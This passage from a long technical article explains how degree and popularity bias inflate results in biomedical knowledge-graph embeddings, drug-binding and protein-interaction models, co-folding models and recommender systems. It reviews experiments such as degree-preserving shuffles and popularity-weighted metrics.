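which is minus the distance between the point h + r and the point t. Suppose each list has just two numbers, with melanoma at (1, 2) and the relation "associates" at (3, 0). Their sum is (4, 2). A gene at (4, 1) then scores −1 and a gene at (0, 2) scores −4, so the model ranks the gene at (4, 1) higher. Scoring every gene in this way and sorting the results gives a ranked list for melanoma, and experts choose candidates from the top of it.

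Training moves the points until recorded triples score higher than negative examples, which the program usually makes by replacing one end of a recorded triple with a random entity. Suppose it makes 61 negative examples per link, and every entity is equally likely to be the replacement. Each gene then serves as a wrong answer between two and three thousand times on each pass through Hetionet. In the same pass, a gene appears in one recorded triple for each of its links, so a gene with 9,000 links appears 9,000 times and a gene with one link appears once. Training therefore tends to push genes with few links away from the positions of right answers, whatever the question, and to pull hubs towards them.

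### Degree and score across 137 diseases

In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) trained TransE on Hetionet and ranked genes for each of its 137 diseases to measure how closely the scores follow degree. Genes scored well above drugs, tissues and other entities, so the model had learned that the relation requires a gene. Among the genes, however, the score rose with degree for every disease, and the disease's own degree made little difference.

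For two rare diseases, many hubs with no recorded link to the disease outranked genes whose link to it was in the training data. One would expect a model to do best on its training examples. These diseases have only three and six recorded genes, so this result is based on few cases.

Bonner and colleagues also found the correlation between degree and score in four other embedding models, which they tested on breast cancer. It was weakest in ComplEx, which was also the least accurate. With TransE, the correlation also appeared on two other biomedical graphs, though it was weaker on one of them, OpenBioLink. It also appeared when the task was to predict which proteins a drug binds, which proteins interact, or which drugs treat a disease.

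The gene UBC is the most extreme case. It has 9,372 links in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as any other gene, but only one of them is to a disease. It still ranks in the top 100 for every disease:

| Disease | Links of the disease | Rank of UBC in Hetionet | Rank of UBC in OpenBioLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,159 | 60 | 232 |
| Melanoma | 944 | 82 | 1,061 |
| Parkinson's disease | 795 | 59 | 1,599 |
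| Fallopian tube cancer | 29 | 52 | 2,117 |
| Fuchs endothelial dystrophy | 22 | 23 | 3,329 |

The second column counts links in Hetionet. In OpenBioLink, UBC has 5,937 links and five genes have more. The two graphs also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that degree alone explains UBC's lower ranks in OpenBioLink.

Many of UBC's links are probably correct, because the gene codes for ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to many other proteins, often to mark them for breakdown. This wide use also makes UBC a poor drug target, since interfering with it would disturb many processes unrelated to the disease. The ranking is therefore unhelpful here even if every link is correct.

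Some of the advantage of high-degree genes may be justified. Bonner and colleagues point out that a well-studied gene is more likely to gain another disease link than an unknown gene is to gain its first. Genes with more disease links scored higher, but the *share* of a gene's links that went to diseases made little difference. Genes also scored little higher when the graph already recorded that melanoma or Parkinson's disease raises or lowers their activity. That record is specific to the disease, so a model that used the biology in the graph should have benefited from it.

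### Adding and scrambling links

A correlation between degree and score doesn't show that degree causes the score. Perhaps genes that matter in many diseases attract more research, and the model ranks them highly because of what that research found. To separate these explanations, Bonner and colleagues changed a gene's degree without adding any knowledge about it.

Researchers tested TRG, a gene with a single link that the model had ranked last for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy. They added random links from TRG, either to diseases other than the one being tested or to genes, drugs and tissues, then retrained the model from scratch. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random links. TRG rose from the least likely gene to one of the most likely for both diseases.

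TRG's biology didn't change, so its new rank can't reflect a discovery about the gene. This is causal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, because raising the proxy directly didn't raise the target. Similar interventions can happen by accident when people extend a graph. If they add links extracted automatically from publications, and many of those links involve one gene, that gene may rise in the rankings for diseases the publications never discuss. A company that selects genes from the list without changing the graph has a problem closer to regressional Goodhart, because the score it uses mixes relevance with degree.

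A second experiment partly answers the objection that any method that learns from records will go wrong if given false ones, such as random links that make a gene appear to have a part in dozens of diseases. Bonner and colleagues kept the number of UBC's links but replaced the entities at the other end with random ones of the same type. If the model had ranked UBC highly because of its particular partners, UBC's rank should have fallen. Instead, it rose slightly for all four diseases tested, perhaps because some of the new partners were hubs.

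Removing links gave less clear results. When Bonner and colleagues deleted random links from the top-ranked gene without a recorded link to the disease, its rank fell, as expected when a model has less information. Deleting only the gene's links to diseases had little effect, possibly because they were irrelevant to the score or because they were a small share of the gene's links.

### Scrambling what the links mean

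These experiments changed links one gene at a time. In *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, Sosa, Neculae and colleagues (2024) altered whole graphs, changing the meaning of links separately from their arrangement. To remove meaning, they replaced the relation in a triple with a random one, so that "binds" might become "treats". They left the type of link they wanted to predict unchanged. To make hubs less dominant, they deleted three-quarters of all links, mostly those between well-connected entities.

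They used part of Hetionet and GNBR, a graph that a program extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. Their accuracy measure is 1 for perfect ranking and 0 for random ranking. When the models predicted links between diseases and genes, scrambling the relations reduced accuracy by the following amounts:

| Graph and model | Loss with all links | Loss after thinning out the hubs |
|---|---|---|
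| GNBR, TransE | 18% | 55% |
| GNBR, RotatE | 2% | 31% |
| Hetionet, TransE | 32% | 71% |
| Hetionet, RotatE | 7% | 38% |

With the hubs intact, scrambling most of the relations in GNBR barely reduced RotatE's performance. Once the hubs had fewer links, performance depended much more on what the remaining links meant. To check whether smaller graphs were simply more fragile, Sosa and colleagues also deleted links without regard to degree. In a test on Hetionet where TransE matched drugs to diseases, the loss from scrambling rose from 30 to 39 per cent after these deletions, and from 34 to 75 per cent after they thinned out the hubs.

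However, a scrambled relation is false as well as uninformative. Sosa and colleagues also replaced the relations with one neutral label, "relates", and the resulting loss hardly depended on how many links they had deleted. Part of the growing loss in the table may therefore come from false relations misleading the model rather than from the absence of true ones.

### How ranking metrics hide the problem

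Developers usually test these models by hiding some links and having the model rank candidates for the missing entity in each. *Hits@k* is the share of hidden links for which the correct entity ranks in the top k. *Mean reciprocal rank* is the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's rank. Both metrics weight every hidden link equally, so a gene with 300 hidden links counts 300 times as much as a gene with one.

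Suppose one hub gene is the answer to 40 of 100 questions, and 60 other genes are the answer to one each. A list that puts the hub first for every disease has a Hits@1 of 40 per cent, although it finds only one of the 61 genes. An overall average would also hide the difference in Bonner and colleagues' tests, where the right answer reached the top ten 12 per cent of the time when it was a gene with more than 1,000 links, but only 1 per cent of the time when it had fewer than 200.

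Mohamed, Parambath and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Agnostic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, proposed weighting an entity x by

w(x) ∝ 1 / N(x)^β,

where N(x) is the number of times x appears in the graph. A β of −1 favours popular entities, 0 treats all entities alike, and 1 favours rare ones. On two graphs of general knowledge, the accuracy of all four models they tested fell as β rose. But their formula applies the entity weights within each triple, to divide the credit between its two ends. A link between two rare entities therefore counts no more than a link of the same type between two hubs.

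Moon and Ko (2026) avoid this in *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* by weighting each question separately. The weight is 1/(ε + d)^β, where d is the number of training links of the missing entity and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the hub in the example above has 400 training links and the other genes have ten each, the list that always starts with the hub has a weighted Hits@1 of 40 per cent at β = 0, about 10 per cent at β = 0.5 and under 2 per cent at β = 1.

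The choice of weight can change which model ranks first. On a benchmark of relations between words, RotatE ranked last of four models at β = 0 and first at β = 0.8, though its lead was only 0.375 to 0.368. There is no correct value of β, and a few very rare entities can largely determine the result when β is high.

Results are easier to interpret when they are reported by degree, next to those of a degree-only baseline. *NovelHTI*, which predicts the proteins that medicinal herbs act on, reports them this way. For proteins with fewer than ten links, the baseline found about 5 per cent of the true targets and the model found more than 75 per cent, so degree alone could not have produced the model's result. The direction of the bias also needs checking in each case. In *MSAT*, which predicts adverse reactions to Chinese medicines, reactions were hardest to predict for the best-connected medicines,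 probably because their records were noisier.

### Degree-aware negatives and extra training data

Random negative examples make link prediction tests too easy, including biomedical ones. In *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance*, Cappelletti, Rekerle and colleagues (2024) create each negative by drawing two recorded links at random and pairing the start of one with the end of the other. This makes the negatives degree-aware, much like those of Aiyappa and colleagues.

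The Matthews correlation coefficient measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing. In a graph of drugs and proteins, one method's score fell from 0.90 with random negative examples to 0.17 with degree-aware ones. On pairs of genes whose joint loss kills a cell, the same method fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Twenty genes appear in 85 per cent of those pairs, so a biologist looking for new partners of one of them needs the degree-aware test.

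Part of the fall to 0.17 may be due to the coefficient itself, which depends on where the classifier sets the boundary between "link" and "no link". A boundary that suits poorly connected negatives can be wrong for well-connected ones, even if the ranking still contains useful information. Some of the well-connected negatives may also be true links that nobody has recorded.

Changing the negatives used in *training* would alter the scores themselves. Let p(t | h, r) be the share of recorded triples with head h and relation r that have tail t, and let q(t) be the chance of drawing t as a negative. With m negatives per true link, a fully flexible model trained with logarithmic loss learns the score

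ln [ p(t | h, r) / (m · q(t)) ].

Suppose gene X accounts for 1/500 of the gene links across all diseases and 1/500 of those for melanoma. Gene Y accounts for 1/10,000 of the links overall but 1/1,000 of those for melanoma. If q is the same for every gene, X ranks above Y because 1/500 is larger than 1/1,000. If q follows each gene's overall share, the ratio p/q is 1 for X and 10 for Y, so Y ranks first. Degree-aware training gives higher ranks to genes that are unusually common for the disease. It would be the wrong choice if the only goal were to guess the next link, since X is still twice as likely as Y.

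Another remedy is to create more training data for rare entities. Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, found that a model's accuracy depended mainly on how often the missing entity had completed triples with the same relation, and much less on its other links. UBC ranks near the top despite having only one disease link. This doesn't contradict their finding, because they measured how well models find true answers, and UBC's rank shows that a hub can also be a frequent wrong answer.

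KG-Mixup blends two triples that share a tail. From (Europe, has country, Germany) and (Belgium, borders, Germany), it makes an artificial triple with the same tail, whose head is a weighted average of the vectors for Europe and Belgium and whose relation is a similar average. It does this only for entity-relation pairs that are rare in the training data. On one general benchmark, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.124 to 0.139 for rare pairs and stayed at about 0.71 for the most common pairs, so most of the gap remained.

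### Tests on drug repurposing

Researchers often treat drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, as predicting links between drugs and diseases. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses degree, the number of links an entity has, as the basis for measuring how informative that entity is. Its method groups similar concepts before counting their links because heavily studied subjects often have many near-duplicate entries.

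Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026), in *KG-bench*, trained six graph neural networks on a 2021 database and tested them on treatments added by 2024. The best had an AUC of 0.91. The entities in true pairs had an average of 61 links (their degree), compared with 17 in random pairs, and one network predicted some well-connected drugs for more than 2,000 diseases. Wei and colleagues attribute that network's good ranking mainly to such differences in degree and to its confidence in rejecting false pairs.

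Their other results don't quite fit this explanation. They shuffled the recorded treatments while preserving the degree of each drug and disease, then retrained the networks. All six fell to an AUC between 0.45 and 0.51. The true test pairs were still much better connected than the random ones, so a network that relied only on degree should have stayed above chance. The networks evidently needed the real pairings of drugs and diseases. Drugs with no recorded disease in the training data also received about the same scores as the others, with medians of 0.394 and 0.399.

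In *MARS*, DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) studied a system designed to explain its predictions. It predicts a drug's effect by following a path through the graph, for example from cortisone to the receptor it activates, then to a second protein and finally to inflammation. The system was supposed to learn which kinds of path make biological sense, but its correct predictions often relied on a shortcut, node degree. They investigated this with a degree-preserving shuffle, then cut the links between proteins from about 87,000 to 10,000, starting with those between the largest hubs. After these changes, the system performed about as well as the leading models, and its explanations agreed with known mechanisms.

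The evidence varies from system to system. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of the field, describes degree shortcuts as plausible and testable but not universal. It recommends checking for them with shuffled graphs, degree-only baselines and tests on unseen entities.

Laboratory experiments could show whether a particular system's predictions about hub genes are accurate, but only if they are designed to test this. Bonner and colleagues describe a project in which experts cut a model's top 600 genes for rheumatoid arthritis to 55 before testing. If experts remove hubs like UBC at that stage, the success rate of the remaining genes depends on their judgement as well as the model's ranking. A better experiment would skip this filter and compare hubs with obscure genes of similar rank. It would also test the same hubs in randomly chosen diseases, because if a hub does equally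 well in those, its result for arthritis is weak evidence of a specific link.

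## Drug-binding models that learn from annotation counts

Most drugs act by binding to a protein, and testing a molecule against a protein in the laboratory takes time and money. Researchers therefore train models to predict which pairs will bind, using the molecule's chemical structure, written as a string of characters, and the protein's amino acid sequence. A model that had learned the chemistry behind binding should also work for molecules and proteins that nobody has tested. But some leading models learned mostly which molecules and proteins tend to have positive test results.

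### The degree ratio

BindingDB is a public database of measurements of how tightly molecules bind to proteins. A common measure is the dissociation constant Kd, a concentration that is lower when binding is tighter. DeepPurpose, a collection of deep-learning models, uses BindingDB pairs with a known Kd. It counts a pair as binding if its Kd is below 30 nanomolar and as non-binding otherwise, which makes 16 per cent of the records positive. The negative examples are all measured pairs, so they avoid the usual problem of treating untested pairs as non-binding.

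Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, showed that a model can still do well on these data by counting records. If an item has k⁺ positive records and k⁻ negative ones, its *degree ratio* is

ρ = k⁺ / (k⁺ + k⁻),

the share of its recorded tests that were positive. The molecule Ripk1-IN-7, for example, has one positive record and two negative ones, so its ratio is 0.33. Most molecules are at one extreme or the other. Of the 10,416 in the data, 3,084 have only positive records and 6,539 have only negative ones. About half of the 1,391 proteins also have records of only one kind.

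Chatterjee and colleagues built a degree-only baseline that uses each item's k⁺ and k⁻ and no chemistry. When records are sparse, its odds of binding for molecule i and protein j are approximately

[ρᵢ / (1 − ρᵢ)] · [ρⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ)] · [(1 − p) / p],

where p is the share of positive records in the whole dataset. Let p be 0.16, and suppose molecule A was positive in three of its four tests and molecule B in one of four. For a protein that was positive in half of its tests, the baseline gives A a 94 per cent chance of binding and B a 64 per cent chance. For a protein that was positive in one test out of ten, the chances are 64 and 16 per cent. A ranks above B both times, and would do so for any other protein, because the protein's ratio multiplies every molecule's odds by the same amount. The baseline's predictions are therefore nonspecific.

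This shortcut depends on two patterns in the BindingDB data as well as uneven degrees. Proteins with more records tend to bind more tightly (the rank correlation between degree and average Kd is −0.47), and hubs vary less than other items. The preprint of the same work, *AI-Bind* (Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues, 2021), tests these conditions on artificial networks with the same degrees as the real proteins. The degree-only baseline had an AUC of 0.84 with both patterns present, 0.64 when hubs varied as much as everything else, and about 0.5 when binding strength had no relation to degree.

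### Swapping the structures

The best DeepPurpose model and the degree-only baseline both had an AUC of 0.86 on the BindingDB data. DeepPurpose's predictions for a protein had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the protein's degree ratio. Chatterjee and colleagues then randomly reassigned the chemical structures and protein sequences in the training data, but kept each item's numbers of positive and negative records the same. A structure could still identify an item, but it no longer carried information about why the item binds. The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.84. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, DeepPurpose scored slightly higher than the baseline, 0.64 to 0.61, and shuffling reduced its score to 0.62.

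These tests mostly used molecules and proteins that also appeared in the training data. In an inductive test, where both items are new, the baseline has no counts to use and gives every pair the same probability, p, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. The scores for familiar and new items were as follows:

| Dataset | Model | AUC, both items seen | AUC, neither item seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BindingDB | Degree-only baseline | 0.83 | 0.50 |
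| BindingDB | DeepPurpose | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| BindingDB | MolTrans | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Network-derived | Degree-only baseline | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Network-derived | DeepPurpose | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Network-derived | MolTrans | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Network-derived | AI-Bind | 0.79 | 0.75 |

(The scores for seen items on the network-derived data come from the preprint. Its other figures differ slightly from the published ones, with 0.85 for DeepPurpose overall, 0.60 for DeepPurpose on new items and 0.745 for AI-Bind.)

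MolTrans, a model designed to make better use of molecular structure, did much better than the baseline on familiar items, so it had probably learned more than the degree ratio. The rest of what it learned helped little with new molecules and proteins. Its inductive score varied by about 0.10 between runs, so it may have been no better than chance.

### Distant pairs and pre-trained features

Chatterjee and colleagues built the second dataset in the table for their own system, AI-Bind. The system's first remedy is to give each molecule and protein both positive and negative examples. The researchers drew a network of known binding pairs, in which a molecule and a protein that bind are one step apart. If that protein also binds a second molecule, and the second molecule binds a second protein, the first molecule and the second protein are three steps apart. On average, pairs more than seven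 steps apart bound too weakly to count as binding in BindingDB. The researchers therefore used pairs seven steps apart as negative training examples, and removed any molecule or protein that had only positive or only negative examples.

They avoided more distant pairs in training because the same few obscure molecules at the edge of the network would have become negatives for every protein, creating a new shortcut. For testing, they used pairs at least eleven steps apart, along with measured non-binders.

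The second remedy is to learn general patterns in molecules and proteins before seeing any binding data. One program learned which chemical fragments occur together in 19.9 million compounds, and another learned which short stretches occur together in 546,790 proteins. AI-Bind's best model takes the numerical descriptions these programs produce and learns only how to predict binding from them.

This model had an AUC of 0.75 on new items. The reported improvement over DeepPurpose is 24 per cent, which matches a comparison of 0.745 with 0.60, but those scores come from different datasets. On the network-derived data alone, the improvement is about 16 per cent.

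It's less clear what the model learned. When Chatterjee and colleagues replaced its inputs with random numbers, its AUC on new items fell to 0.47, so it does use the structures. But when they replaced the pre-trained descriptions with simple properties, such as the number of carbon atoms in the molecule or of each amino acid in the protein, the AUC was still 0.73. Perhaps these properties are enough because molecules at the edge of the network differ in their general make-up from well-connected ones. If so, the score partly reflects how the researchers chose the test's negative examples.

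The pre-trained version did agree better with *docking*, a simulation that fits a molecule into a protein's surface and estimates how strongly it binds. Its rank correlation with the docking energies was −0.51, compared with −0.10 for the version that used simple properties (a negative correlation shows agreement, because lower energy means stronger binding). Of the 84 top predictions, 74 also counted as binding in docking. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because even AI-Bind's lowest-ranked pairs had a median energy of −3.0 kilocalories per mole, which is below the binding threshold of −1.75.

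### Proteins that bind other proteins

Developers of models that read two protein sequences and predict whether the proteins interact had typically reported accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent. Bernett and colleagues retrained six such deep-learning models on seven standard datasets and tested separately for two shortcuts, the degree ratio and similarity to known proteins.

To isolate the first, they shuffled the interactions in the training data while preserving each protein's degree, and left the test data unchanged. Some models still reached an accuracy of up to 97 per cent. Simple arithmetic shows how. In one dataset, 87 per cent of the interacting test pairs included a protein whose training records were mostly positive, and 86 per cent of the non-interacting pairs included one whose records were mostly negative. A model that got all of these right and guessed the rest would have an accuracy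 of

0.865 + 0.135 / 2 ≈ 0.93,

which is close to what most methods achieved. The builders of this dataset had caused the problem themselves by choosing the negative pairs evenly across proteins, although a few hubs dominated the positive ones. In another dataset, whose builders had tried to remove the influence of hubs from the test, the same calculation gives 73 per cent, and again most methods scored about that.

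Similarity is a separate shortcut, because close relatives of two interacting proteins may well interact too. SPRINT, a program that looks for matching stretches of sequence and does not use degree, did about as well as the deep-learning models on the large datasets.

Bernett and colleagues then divided the proteins into two groups with as little sequence similarity between them as possible, trained on one group and tested on the other. Every method performed at or near chance. Because this split removes both shortcuts, the result doesn't show which one mattered more, but it is strong evidence that the models had not learned how proteins fit together. The researchers also published a new benchmark with dissimilar proteins and balanced degrees. The best of the tested methods had an accuracy of 56 per cent, where guessing would give 50. According to *Democratizing protein language models with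 parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the benchmark has 163,192 training pairs, so a shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the low accuracy.

### Newer models and familiar protein families

*Co-folding* models, such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein and a molecule together. Boltz-2 and Nesso-1, a model released in 2026, also predict how strongly the two bind. Because these models represent the physical contact between the molecule and the protein, they might depend less on past records.

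Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested this using PDBbind, a database of structures with measured binding strengths. They grouped proteins into families by sequence and counted the structures in each family. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured strength for families of different sizes. All the pairs fall within the same range of strengths, because a wider range alone would raise the correlation. The last column is for a simple model that uses the molecule's fragments and the protein's amino-acid composition, and was trained without the test family.

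| Structures in the family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 2–5 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 6–20 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 21–80 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 81–300 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Over 300 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The Boltz-2 figures are uncertain because the researchers ran out of computing time after 583 structures. The pattern for Nesso-1 remained after they adjusted for protein length, publication year and several other factors, and when they used only proteins whose exact sequence appeared once in the database.

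Part of the overall score could come from something much like the degree ratio. Under a random split, predicting the average binding strength for each protein's family gives a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.59 for Nesso-1 across all families. A model given only the protein, not the molecule, reaches about 0.64 under a random split but between 0.25 and 0.33 on families absent from its training data. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues warn that developers who compare model versions on a random split are therefore partly selecting for the ability to recognize families.

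Nesso-1 also gets better at ranking molecules *within* a family as the family grows, from a correlation of about zero for families of two to five structures to 0.54 for the largest. A family average can't explain this improvement, because it gives every molecule in a family the same score. The model seems to learn real differences between molecules, but only for families with plenty of examples. After the researchers controlled for family size, their measure of a molecule's similarity to known molecules made no significant difference.

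Family size is also an imperfect measure of exposure in training. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues don't know exactly what the models trained on, and little-studied families may be harder for other reasons. In a separate test of where molecules bind, the docking program smina, which had not learned from these families, succeeded for 86 per cent of proteins from large families and 62 per cent of proteins that were the only members of their families. Some of the drop for new proteins therefore occurs because those proteins are harder.

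Missing information explains another part. Boltz-2 can take in related sequences from other species, which carry clues about a protein's shape. Without them, it placed the molecule correctly for 66 per cent of the proteins from large families and 2 per cent of the others. Adding the sequences raised the figure for the others to 46 per cent and left the figure for large families unchanged. The model's training had not changed, so most of the original gap can't be due to a fixed inability to handle unfamiliar families.

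Simple properties of the molecule can also predict binding about as well as a complex model. *Predicting or Pretending* (Yang, Shen and Huang, 2020) found that a neural network predicted binding strength about as well from the molecules alone as from the molecules and proteins together. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues report a recent example with 643 candidate compounds for blocking an enterovirus protein, whose family had only two earlier structures. Ranking the compounds by weight gave a correlation of 0.47 with measured strength, compared with 0.49 for Nesso-1 and 0.40 for Boltz-2.

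### New molecules in a known pocket

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found a different kind of dependence on training data. They tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended. All four did worse the less a structure resembled its closest training example. A training example counted as similar only if it had a similar molecule in a similar position in a similar pocket. Boltz-2, which had trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, was no better on unfamiliar cases.

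Counts mattered less here. The models did somewhat better on molecules with more than a hundred close relatives in the training data, such as common cofactors, even in unfamiliar settings. But the overall trend remained when Škrinjar and colleagues removed these molecules and kept one example from each cluster of similar structures, so a few heavily studied families did not cause it. The models usually found the right pocket but had difficulty with molecules that sit in a known pocket in a new way.

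Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They tested co-folding models on their own unpublished structures of hundreds of new molecules bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein, so no model could have trained on them. Across the 489 structures good enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 per cent of the molecules correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53 per cent, and conventional docking placed 40 per cent. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a molecule resembled those in the training data.

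This is good evidence that co-folding models can handle new molecules, but Mac1 was not a new protein. Up to 326 structures from the same project were public before the models' training data ended, and the new molecules all bind at the same site, often through the same contacts. The models also rarely predicted large changes in the protein's shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop swings open and 4 of the 19 in which the backbone twists, although it placed the molecules accurately.

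The results are compatible if these models learn how molecules typically sit in particular pockets. They can then place an unfamiliar molecule that binds in a familiar way, even without predicting how the protein changes shape, but little of what they learned applies when the binding position is new. Chemists improving molecules for a well-studied protein can therefore expect better predictions than chemists starting work on a protein with no known relatives.

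## Popularity in recommender systems

A *recommender system* is a program that picks which films, songs or products a website shows each visitor. Visitors mostly click on what it shows them, and those clicks become its training data. A program that learns from biologists' records has much less control over its data, because it affects which proteins they choose to study only indirectly.

### What a click count measures

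A common type of recommender, *matrix factorization*, resembles the embedding models for knowledge graphs. It gives every user u and every item i a list of numbers, vᵤ and wᵢ, and predicts the user's response as

vᵤ · wᵢ + aᵤ + bᵢ + c.

The first term is large when the item suits the user's tastes. The other terms are a general level c and adjustments for the user and the item. Training changes all these numbers until the predictions fit the recorded responses. If the records are clicks and the developers treat every missing click as a zero, an item with many clicks gets a high item adjustment bᵢ, which raises it in every user's ranking regardless of taste.

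But a click requires a user both to see an item and to like it. Suppose a website has 1,000 users, who click on an item exactly when they see it and like it:

| Item | Users who saw it | Share of them who liked it | Clicks | Expected clicks if all 1,000 saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 10% | 90 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 20% | 20 | 200 |

A ranks first by clicks, but B ranks first by the share of viewers who clicked, and B is the better choice if the target is the number of people who find something they like. However, B's share of 20 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points because B had only 100 viewers, and it will be too high if the website showed B mainly to people who were likely to enjoy it.

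The outcome depends on the selection pressure. If the website divides its next 1,000 showings in proportion to the latest clicks, A gets 818 and B gets 182. A's advantage in showings, which started at 9 to 1, halves every round to 4.5 to 1, then 2.25 to 1, then 1.1 to 1, and B overtakes A in the round after that. If the website instead shows only the item with the most clicks, A gets another 100 clicks, B gets none, and B never catches up. This is causal Goodhart, because showing A to more people raises its count without making anyone like it more. Urn models describe runaway counts of this kind mathematically.

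### Why offline tests favour popular items

Developers usually test a recommender on past records before trying it on users. In such an *offline* test, they hide some of the clicks and check whether the recommender suggests the hidden items to the users who clicked on them. If they hide a fifth of the clicks in the example, the test set contains 18 clicks on A and 4 on B. A program that suggests A to everyone scores 18 hits, and one that suggests B to everyone scores 4, although B would please twice as many people. The test treats a user who never saw B like one who saw it and wasn't interested. Link prediction tests that hide links at random favor hubs for the same reason.

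A list of the most popular items can perform fairly well compared with much more complex models. Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, found that such a list was about half as accurate as personalised algorithms on two standard film-rating datasets, MovieLens and Netflix.

That comparison may underrate the popularity baseline. Ji, Sun and Zhang point out that the usual baseline counts ratings over the whole dataset, so it can suggest films that were not popular when the user visited, or that came out after the user's last visit. Measuring popularity at the time of each visit improved the baseline by 70 per cent or more on MovieLens. An improvement of that size would close most of the gap if the personalised algorithms' results stayed the same, but the two studies used different set-ups. Ji and colleagues also found that people who rate few films tend to follow the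 crowd, while those who rate many follow their own interests, so popularity is a better guide to what the first group will choose.

Complex models can also get their accuracy from popularity. Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015) compared many algorithms and found that some of the accurate ones recommended mostly top sellers or items from only a tiny part of the catalogue. A developer who picks the model with the best offline score may pick one of these.

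The direction of the bias depends on what the test counts. Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues (2020) found in *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* that metrics reward popular items when they count successful suggestions and penalise popular items when they count unsuccessful ones. In the example, 810 people saw A and didn't like it, compared with 80 for B, so A also has more recorded failures.

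### When the crowd is a good guide

These flaws in the test don't show that popularity is a bad guide. Cañamares and Castells worked out when it is a good one. Let p(like | i) be the share of all users who would like item i, and let p(rated | like, i) be the chance that a user who would like it has found it and rated it. An item's count of positive ratings is then proportional to

p(like | i) · p(rated | like, i).

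A website that has to show everyone the same list should rank items by p(like | i), at least while few people have rated any one item. Ranking by the count gives the same order if the second factor is the same for every item. Suppose half the people who would like a song find and rate it, whichever song it is. A song that 200 people would like gets 100 positive ratings, and a song that 100 people would like gets 50, so the order is right. The second factor can be equal across items when people find things through a good search engine or friends who know their tastes.

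In other cases, an item's chance of being found does not depend on whether a user would like it, perhaps because it depends on an advertising budget. The click count is then the product of liking and exposure, and whichever varies more between items largely determines the ranking. Nine times as many people saw A as saw B, but users are only twice as likely to like B, so the count wrongly ranks A higher. If 500 people had seen A and 400 had seen B, the items would have received 50 and 80 clicks, and the count would have ranked them correctly.

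Cañamares and Castells compared the count with the *average rating*, by which they mean the share of an item's ratings that are positive:

| What determines whether a user has rated an item | True accuracy of the count | True accuracy of the average rating | Winner in an offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the user likes it | Best possible | Best possible | Tie |
| Only which item it is | From about random to near the best | Best possible | The count |
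| Any mixture, averaged over all possibilities | Slightly above random | Better than the count | The count |

("Best possible" here means the best single list for everyone. The last row comes from a simulation that treats all mixtures as equally likely, which real markets need not do.)

To test the theory, Cañamares and Castells needed ratings from people who had not chosen what to rate. They took about 1,000 random tracks from the music service Deezer and paid about 1,000 people to each listen to roughly 100 of them, chosen at random. The listeners reported whether they liked each track and whether they had heard it before. The researchers could then give a recommender only the ratings of tracks that people already knew, as a real website would have, and check its suggestions against all the ratings.

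Popularity did well on the ordinary offline test, much as it did on MovieLens. When measured against all the ratings, its first suggestion was slightly worse than a random one, and ranking by average rating did better. Of two versions of a personalised algorithm, the one that favours popular items did better on the ordinary test but worse when measured against all the ratings.

One possible reason popularity could do worse than chance is that a recommender skips songs a user has already rated, so it suggests a well-known song only to people who have not come across it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people would like a famous song, and 240 of them already know it, along with 70 people who don't like it. Of the 690 who remain, only 60, or 9 per cent, would like it. A song that nobody has heard and that 15 per cent would like is a better suggestion for them.

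One dataset of random music tracks can't show how often this happens. A primer on the field, *Recommender Systems* (2023), describes later experiments in which biased and unbiased data mostly gave the same ranking of systems. It concludes from this work that feedback loops can sometimes be beneficial.

Popularity can also help or harm depending on how much people explore. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) modelled a market in which each item has a fixed quality and exploring takes effort. Choosing popular items helped the best ones rise only when the effort required was within a narrow middle range. A plausible explanation is that popularity contains little information about quality when hardly anyone explores, and people have little need of it when exploring is easy.

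### Eight copies of one music market

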